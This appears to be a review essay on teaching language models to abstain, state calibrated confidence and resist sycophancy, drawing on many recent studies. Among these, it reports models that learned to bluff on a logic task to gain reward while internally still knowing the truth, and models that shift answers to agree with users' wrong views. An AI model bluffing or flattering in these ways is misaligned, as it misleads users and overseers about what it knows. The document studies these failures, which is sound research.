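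Once a model has nearly stopped answering, it can't easily recover. If all the replies in a group are "I don't know", they all score zero and none beats the average. Because the group contains no answers, training can't reward a correct one. In the two runs with the highest penalty, answers disappeared from the training samples somewhere between steps 40 and 80.

The title calls honesty a race because the model also gets better at mathematics as it trains. With a penalty of 2.9, its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, so answering began to earn more reward than abstaining before the model had stopped answering. With a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 80%, well short of the required 90%.

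Even the model trained with a penalty of 2.9 was only slightly selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest.

In the logic task, whether the model learned to be honest depended heavily on real feedback. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some rules. It always earned some reward for saying that the conclusion followed, even without a proof, but it earned a reward for saying that the conclusion didn't follow only if a program accepted its demonstration. In nine runs, bluffing initially earned more than an honest attempt. Five of these runs still ended with the model mostly honest, because its demonstrations improved. In those five, bluffing had initially earned only 5% to 8% more. Whenever the initial difference was at least 25%, the model ended up bluffing. In nine matching runs, honest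 attempts earned the same average reward at first, but a lottery decided which attempts were rewarded, instead of a check of the demonstrations. In all nine, the model ended up bluffing almost every time.

The bluffing models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to tell which conclusions followed. In ten models that had learned to bluff, it still ranked a random true conclusion above a random false one at least 92% of the time. In the terms used for people, training had done more damage to what the models said than to their monitoring.

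### Keeping some answers alive

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same collapse in other tasks. In one, a small network had to get through a maze but could retreat to a nearby safe square. Reaching the goal earned 1, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When the safe square earned 0.1, the network stopped using it. At 0.2, it reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more, it always went to the safe square.

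They trace the problem to the way ordinary training adds up rewards. The less often a model answers, the weaker the push to answer more. Their remedy is to train on logarithms of the chances instead. If abstaining earns c points, a number between 0 and 1, the model tries to make this as large as possible:

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(1 − chance of a wrong answer).

Suppose c is 0.4 and a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and abstains otherwise. Raising that 1% to 2% without adding errors improves its average reward by only 0.006, but improves the logarithmic score by about 0.42, because doubling a tiny chance counts as much as doubling a large one. Training on the logarithmic score therefore pushes the model strongly towards answering again.

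Under the formula, the model should still answer every time when its chance of being right is above c. Below c, it should answer just often enough for a share of 1 − c of all its replies to be wrong. For example, if c is 0.8, a model with a 50% chance of being right would answer 40% of the time, and 20% of all its replies would be wrong. The usual threshold is stricter, because under it the model should never answer such a question.

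Arora and colleagues trained models to respond to five instructions, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from a hard American mathematics competition, the larger model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time under the boldest instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious one, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

They also had a model play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. A model that earned half a point in training for surviving without finishing won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model that earned points only for winning. So rewarding safe play doesn't always reduce wins, perhaps because careful play leads to positions that are easier to win.

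### Following a stated target

A fixed penalty teaches a model one level of caution, but a user may want a bold guess in a quiz and near certainty about a drug. Developers would like one model that can do both. The obvious approach is to put a confidence target t, such as 75%, in the prompt and set the training penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t).

An earlier attempt at this failed because the model behaved the same whatever confidence target it received. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the standard training method scales rewards. The method subtracts the average reward for a group of replies from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This can cancel out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose four of eight replies are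 wrong and four are "I don't know", which earns 0. With a penalty of 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers are scaled to −1 and abstentions to +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the scaled rewards are again −1 and +1.

The target made a difference only in the rare groups that contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. This doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because it shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor.

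Their smaller model, with four billion adjustable numbers, learned to abstain more often as the target rose. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. The share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model much less, on only 504 questions, and had less success. They tested it on other trivia questions with stated thresholds of 65% and 85%. Before training, the model answered 79% of these questions and got 43% of its answers wrong. After training with penalties that matched the stated thresholds, it answered about 28% and got 22% of its answers wrong.

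The model had become more careful, but it hardly adjusted to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions it answered fell by only two percentage points, the same drop as in a model trained with a fixed penalty. Like the intelligence analysts who took an online course in calibration, the model seems to have learned to be cautious in general.

### Paying for an honest percentage

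A model can also give its answer together with a stated probability, and leave the user to decide whether that is good enough. Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT train models to do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their reward, known as RLCR, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for misjudged confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where q is the stated probability, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out the two cases. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q².

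Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports 70% confidence, it earns 0.91 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.49. If it reports 100%, it earns 1 or −1, which averages only 0.40. The average reward for an honest report is p², where p is the chance of being right, so the model also raises its reward by finding better answers.

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it fails badly here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly says so scores 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. It would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. In a toy experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model had to name the right option in each round. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it soon nearly always named a nonexistent option with 0% confidence,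 which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right and was also well calibrated.

A language model can exploit the logarithmic score in this way because it chooses its answer as well as its confidence, whereas a weather forecaster doesn't choose whether it rains. The model's reward therefore also has to be higher for useful answers.

He and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method and with ordinary training for accuracy. For RLCR, they counted an answer only if its stated confidence reached the target. The score in the table is an average over targets from 0% to 90%. At each target t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing.

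| Model size | Training | Right when it must answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | For accuracy | 58.2% | 0.167 |
| | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.235 |
| | With stated targets | 57.4% | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | For accuracy | 64.0% | 0.195 |
| | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.236 |
| | With stated targets | 64.1% | 0.261 |

Both methods improved the scores with almost no loss of accuracy. RLCR did better with the smaller model, and stated targets did better with the larger one. The RLCR model gave its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user couldn't set a threshold between, say, 80% and 90%. Arora and colleagues also found that on mathematics problems their own method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with a threshold.

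### Better answers or better silence?

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it has learned when to hold back, or because it has learned to answer better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated these explanations by comparing models before and after training with *TruthRL*'s rewards. For the models before that training, an outside program withheld the least certain answers. Both systems answered the same number of questions.

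The program's success depended on how it measured certainty. When it used only the probability the model assigned to its answer, 59% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. For a second program, which sampled several answers and checked whether they meant the same thing, the figure was 84.6%. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions *TruthRL* abstained on. *TruthRL* was therefore no better than the second program at choosing when to abstain, and its remaining advantage came from more accurate answers.

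Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and left the decision to abstain to a separate program that read the model's internal activity. At the same rate of answering, this combination's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL*'s, though *TruthRL* did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A user can also make such a program stricter or more lenient at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the *TruthRL* model with a different reward for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. The vanishing penalties that He and colleagues describe may partly explain this.

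Terven and colleagues also got their clearest result from a separate judge, a copy of the model trained to predict whether an answer was right. They showed only the answers that passed. Compared with a simpler filter that used the original model's own estimate, the judge raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while a higher penalty mainly makes a model answer less.

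### Naming what is missing

Some questions are unanswerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a problem that requires x² + y but doesn't give a value for y. A helpful reply would decline to answer and point out that y is missing. Economists recommend checking whether a question put to an expert was answerable, and developers can easily do that here because they know which training questions have no answer.

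Apart from a point for the right format, the rewards are as follows.

| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | −1 | 1 |

A model that would get half of the answerable questions right should abstain when the chance that a question has no answer is above 60%, provided it can say what is missing. If it can't, that chance should be at least 83% before it abstains.

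But this reward doesn't teach a model to admit its own ignorance. On a question that has an answer, a wild guess scores zero and "I don't know" loses a point. A model that recognises a question as answerable should therefore always guess, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Liang and colleagues first showed a small model worked examples of good replies, then trained it with these rewards. On their own test, it declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly said what was missing in 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% and correctly said what was missing in 46.5%. Another language model judged the explanations, so the figures for them may include some of its mistakes.

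Including unanswerable questions in the training made the model less accurate on answerable ones than it would otherwise have been. A comparison with the original model doesn't show this, because accuracy on answerable questions still rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and wrongly saying "I don't know" to them became only slightly more common, going from 18.8% to 20.4%. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy reached 67.5% and false refusals fell to 0.5%, but the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions.

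The penalty for false refusals mattered too. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of those it could have been expected to answer. With prompting alone, using five examples that included one unanswerable question, the original small model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%.

### Does it carry over to new subjects?

Several of these models held back more sensibly on material they hadn't trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues found that what their models learned from medical questions carried over to another medical dataset. The share of unanswerable questions that Liang and colleagues' model declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one outside benchmark and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another.

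Arora and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on questions about history, medicine, geography and morality, many of which had no good answer. Under more cautious instructions, it abstained more on questions that it couldn't answer reliably. On a measure that counts both missed and needless abstentions, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 under the most cautious instruction and 0.47 under a bolder one, while a standard model of similar size scored 0.59. Although the model had learned from problems that were too hard for it, it also held back on questions with missing information.

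The results were worse for factual questions. Terven and colleagues applied their trained judge to a second set of trivia questions without adjusting it. It still beat the simpler filter on average, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and it would have scored higher by withholding every answer. Their automatic marking rejected some valid answers, but correcting the ones they reviewed by hand wasn't enough to show a positive score.

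He and colleagues had trained their models on mathematics and general knowledge. The larger model came close to its targets on a broad benchmark that includes a lot of science, but fell far short on a revised version of SimpleQA. The reported shortfall implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, averaged over targets from 10% to 90%, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. It answered fewer of these questions than a model trained only for accuracy, but it could barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones. He and colleagues think this is because errors on such questions mostly come from facts the model never learned. A model can find a mistake in a mathematics problem by checking its working, but an invented date has no working to check.

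## Can an audience be built into a model's training?

Developers can use an answer key for trivia and mathematics, but most requests to a chatbot, such as explaining a diagnosis or improving a cover letter, don't have one. For these, developers pay people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they choose. These raters are the closest thing to an audience the model has during training. If they resemble the listeners in the photograph experiments who couldn't check their adviser, they will teach the model to sound sure.

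### How a rater's choice becomes a reward

A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard method, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the scores a and b of two answers predict how likely a rater is to choose the first:

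chance of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model picks up whatever helps to predict raters' choices, including things they never meant to reward. A rater who doesn't know the subject may go by tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors counted for relatively little in raters' overall scores. Raters often have to choose even when they are unsure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that they may then record preferences they don't hold, and recommends giving them an "unsure" option.

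### The price of a hedge

Raters seem to dislike doubt, but only slightly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets in which raters chose between answers, looking for expressions of certainty and doubt. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also a little more common in rejected texts. Raters liked plain statements best, and chose texts with hedges 9% less often than plain ones. The hedges may not explain all of that gap, because a writer who knows less probably hedges more and also writes a worse answer.

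A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings means that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The test exaggerates the problem, because the openings contained no answer and the reward model could score only their wording. But it shows how training a reward model can turn raters' slight dislike of doubtful wording into a large penalty.

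Leng and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. Preference-trained language models also mostly rated their own confidence near the top of the scale, while earlier versions of the same models used a wider range.

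Those experiments are two years old, but newer reward models show the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer was hedged instead, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Developers who use language models as raters face a similar problem. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that wording of this kind swayed all five models it tested, although more capable ones were less susceptible.

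This matches what human listeners did when they had no feedback. A human adviser may not act on the small gain in credibility that comes from sounding sure, but reinforcement learning repeatedly reinforces any behavior that has such an advantage. Even a small advantage can therefore end up shaping most of a model's answers.

### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on answers that raters chose, and the reverse on answers they rejected. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered a Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

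The other remedy strips the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left, and adds

2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed. Calibration improved in the experiments, but this reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because the model gains the most by stating 100% whenever its expected score is even slightly above average. The scores also measure approval, so this training teaches a model how confident to be that people will like its answer.

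Fein and colleagues corrected trained reward models by comparing each model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers and subtracting the difference. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. After the correction, the models still scored plain wording higher where they had ranked the answers correctly, but scored hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. Accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1%. They didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect the pressure of training towards another.

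### How users read a model's confidence

A biased reward matters more because users mostly don't discount what chatbots tell them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and his colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned internally to their answers with the probabilities that people gave after reading the models' explanations. The models' probabilities were much better calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, people mainly erred by overestimating how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities reflected some uncertainty that users needed to know about but that the explanations didn't convey.

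An answer that doesn't mention doubt also comes across as certain. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin, showing them only the beginning of each of its answers. Players relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it sounded certain and about 10% of the time when it sounded doubtful. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it expressed neither certainty nor doubt.

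Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on Marvin earned a point if he was right and lost one if he was wrong, while looking up the answer scored zero. When Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. For the second group, he sounded sure but was wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. These players decided correctly 76% of the time in those five rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, although his wording was by then reliable. For the third group, he sounded doubtful but was right five times. These players decided correctly 66% of the time in those rounds but recovered fully afterwards, to 98%.

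So early overconfidence, unlike early caution, did lasting damage. A rater who compares two answers and moves on never experiences that damage, so one-off choices may not teach a model what serves people over fifty rounds.

Hedges help users when they are in the right places. A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), found that hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people's own answers more accurate, while lowering their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on all of an AI partner's wrong contributions and none of its right ones. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of right ones hardly changed. When the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty instead, 13 of the 42 were on right contributions,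 and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The limit there was the model's ability to recognise its own errors, rather than how the audience responded to hedges.

### "I am unable to answer that question"

None of the experiments on human advisers let the adviser abstain. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention with an AI system. Each of 599 people read replies to 18 questions and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. About half of the answers were right and the rest were wrong. Some people also saw two refusals, and others saw four.

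People liked right answers best, then wrong ones, then refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. Yet for satisfaction, answers scored nearly two points higher than refusals on average, whether right or wrong, while right answers scored only about three quarters of a point higher than wrong ones. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals.

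| Refusals among 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The reasons were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. These reasons helped when refusals were rare, but the gain with four refusals could easily be due to chance. People rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so refusing didn't earn it the extra trust that an expert might hope to gain by admitting ignorance.

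Participants had no money at stake, and someone about to take a drug might feel differently about a confident mistake. But paid raters are in much the same position, and if they share the participants' tastes, preference training will penalise "I don't know" more heavily than a plausible falsehood.

Chatbots may also be changing the audience, by making people less likely to notice their own ignorance and therefore a model's. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people questions chosen so that AI advice would be wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated people's own "I don't know" answers. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them abstain more, but still far less than people without access.

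### Training against a simulated listener

If real listeners reward the wrong things, developers can train a model with an artificial listener that doesn't. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained a speaker model by having a listener model accept or reject its responses. The speaker gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Before the listener saw a response, a program removed the answer itself and left the surrounding words. Otherwise the listener could have relied on its own knowledge. It was meant to stand in for a person who doesn't know the answer and has to go by how sure the speaker sounds.

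The researchers then checked the answers against the key and ranked the outcomes:

- best, a right answer that the listener accepted or a wrong one that it rejected
- next, a right answer that it rejected
- worst, a wrong answer that it accepted.

The speaker was trained on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse outcomes, without a separate reward model. This training favors a model that sounds sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. A model that always sounds sure gets the worst outcome whenever it is wrong.

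In a small test with people, five annotators judged answers the model gave to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The researchers left out questions the annotators knew the answer to.

| Mistral model with 7 billion parameters | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 |
| After training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers from the trained model as from the original, and almost as many right ones. In a larger automatic test, the trained model abstained on 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, even though none of its training examples contained an abstention. It tended to abstain on questions that the original model got wrong, so part of the benefit may come from abstaining, since a listener can hardly accept "I'm not familiar with her work" as an answer.

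To find out what the listener contributed, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained another copy of the model only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. On a separate test of common misconceptions, language-model judges rated 27% of the original model's answers as truthful, 39% of this copy's and 55% of the listener-trained model's. Training with the listener therefore improved truthfulness more than training on correctness alone, but it made the answers somewhat less informative.

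The listener couldn't have done this without the answer key. On its own, it accepted whatever sounded sure, just as the raters did. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' setup is closer to the photograph experiment with free feedback. The training also made the model sometimes rude. When asked in which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model added "Duh" to its statement of 100% confidence.

### A reader who has to make a forecast

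Accepting or rejecting a whole paragraph is crude when it makes several claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by whether people can make well-calibrated forecasts after reading it.

The training has two stages. First, a model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merges them into one that reflects how often each claim came up. If nine paragraphs in ten name the same band, the merged version might express 90% confidence in that answer. The first model then learns to write paragraphs like the merged one in a single attempt. In the second stage, it writes a paragraph in response to a broad request, and a program that plays the reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a specific question. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the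 right answer, which is −0.51 for a probability of 60% and −3.00 for 5%.

A model can't exploit this logarithmic score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, as one did in the toy experiment described earlier. The reward depends on the probability the reader assigns to the right answer, and a useless paragraph gives the reader no basis for assigning it any. A bare "I don't know" scores terribly for the same reason. Band and colleagues regard abstaining as second best, since a doctor can do more with "60% condition A, though B or C are possible" than with no answer.

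The researchers trained a Llama 2 model and compared it with a version trained only to be factually correct. Readers' forecasts were better calibrated with the first model's texts and at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions too. The benefit carried over to biographies, which the model hadn't practised writing. Calibrated doubt doesn't supply missing facts, though. In a paragraph about Rory Byrne, a South African designer of Formula One cars, the model was unsure whether he came from Ireland or Scotland.

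The researchers told their human readers to ignore anything they already knew and rely on the text, so the results show that the wording can convey the right amount of doubt to someone looking for it. They do not show whether a hurried user would notice it. Readers seem to agree roughly on what such wording means. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), annotators sorted models' phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty, and a further annotator typically agreed with the group's choice about 80% to 90% of the time. These three categories are much coarser than the odds Sherman Kent asked his colleagues for.

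Later work has varied the audience. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) has models learn what they know by collaborating with one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) returns to human judges. Its annotators saw three answers from each of two versions of a model and chose the version that expressed its uncertainty better. They were told to ignore whether the answers were correct, which avoids rewarding lucky guesses. But they also judged how natural and varied the hedges sounded, and hedges can sound natural and varied without marking the claims the model is unsure of.

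### When the model knows what the listener thinks

Tetlock's experiments showed that people who know their listener's opinion tend to move towards it. Researchers call the same tendency in language models sycophancy. It is hard to measure fairly because another person's opinion is also evidence, so a sensible adviser might change her estimate on hearing it.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated the two by asking models for probabilities in three ways: with no opinion in the question, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The questions were about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. The table converts the average shifts into percentages for a model that would give 50% when no opinion is included.

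| Model | A stranger believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

Every model shifted more when an opinion came from the user than when it came from a stranger. The two smallest models shifted only for the user, which is hard to defend as a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini shifted almost as much for a stranger, so most of its shift could be ordinary deference to another opinion.

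Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest model on probabilities consistent with its own earlier estimates. In one version of this training, the extra shift for the user fell by about 90%, but the model did not become much more independent. It now moved a long way for strangers too, to about 66% on the same scale, compared with 68% for the user.

Hiding the user's view removes this pull, since the model has nothing to agree with. That is easy in an experiment but harder in conversation, where people often reveal what they hope to hear. Changing who the listener is seems to matter less. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that describing the user as a beginner or an advanced student changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. A person trying to learn from others would give an expert's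 opinion more weight. Newer models still yield to pressure. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), the rate of sycophancy in models' reasoning under the most effective kind of pressure ranged from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

A model is sometimes right to give way. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study in which models changed their answers under pressure in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. But the user can't tell whether she has corrected the model or misled it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot, which tended to offer examples that fitted their current guess. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, but the chatbot's help made them less likely to find the rule.

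Preference training is one likely source of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of sycophancy grow stronger after such training. Fein and colleagues gave reward models questions the models could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a pattern of internal activity had worked for hedging but failed here because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

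People can also become more self-critical when they face an audience whose views they don't know. None of these experiments tests whether models do the same. The baseline in Atwell's study leaves out the user's opinion but doesn't add a critic. The listener in *LACIE* comes closer, since it couldn't see the answer and so couldn't favour one. But it asked no questions, and the speaker never had to defend itself. A direct test would be to tell a model that an expert with unstated views will question its answer, then measure whether its confidence becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones or merely drops.

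## What do people bring to the lesson that a model in training lacks?

People who learn from an audience to say "I don't know" usually have some sense of doubt already. They also expect to meet many of the same people again, want those people to believe them, and can tell a quiz from a request for directions. A model in training may lack any of these, so the same penalties might teach it something different.

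### A sense of doubt

Language models have some information about their own errors. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then judge whether each answer was true. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to "true", and by that measure large models were fairly well calibrated. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence, as they would ask a person. Steyvers and Peters (2025) reviewed both kinds of research in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* and report that a model's internal probabilities consistently separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence does.

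Researchers often measure how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a small model answered questions about pictures of varying quality. On very dark pictures, it got 22% of its answers right but stated an average confidence of 87%. Its stated confidence mostly scored close to 0.5, while its internal confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.99.

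A model's stated confidence may measure its willingness to give an answer better than it measures the answer's accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 on average.

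Some gap would appear even if the models stated honest estimates and acted on them, so for four of the models Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that their answer probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the choice (a typical score of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). The models' stated confidence seems to have reflected, at least partly, how ready they were to stand by an answer. People may do this too, since the Haifa students' confidence ratings also predicted their decisions better than their accuracy.

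Stated confidence is sometimes better than this. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.876. But stated confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues found that three models gave different, stereotyped confidence ratings when told to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age.

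Models therefore have some inner signal, and even those that had learned to bluff in the logic task kept one. But the signal may be less useful than it looks. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true.

### Whose doubt is it?

People's doubt is partly about themselves. A student who never took geography can expect to do badly on capital cities that her classmates find easy. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) looked for this self-knowledge in 20 leading models by asking them whether they could answer particular questions. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, the first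 was hardly more likely to do better.

The table shows how well two kinds of judgment predicted a model's success, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. One is the model's own judgment, averaged over 20 attempts, and the other is the average judgment of all the models.

| Questions | Model | Own judgment | All models' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
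| Many academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986), 168 students ranked questions they had failed to answer by how likely they were to recognise the answer, then took a test on those questions. Their own rankings had an average correlation of 0.28 with their results, compared with 0.12 for rankings based on other people's feelings about the same questions. So the students knew something about their own memories that other people's feelings didn't capture, and the models mostly lacked such knowledge about themselves.

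The students' self-knowledge was still limited. The share of other people who had known each answer predicted a student's results better than her own feeling did, with a correlation of 0.38. The same was true of models in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), where the failure rate of five other models on an item predicted a model's failure better than any reading of its own internal activity. Self-knowledge may also have less to add for models, because they learn from much the same text, while students take different courses and read different books.

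Other tests of self-knowledge have given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could. In another experiment, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

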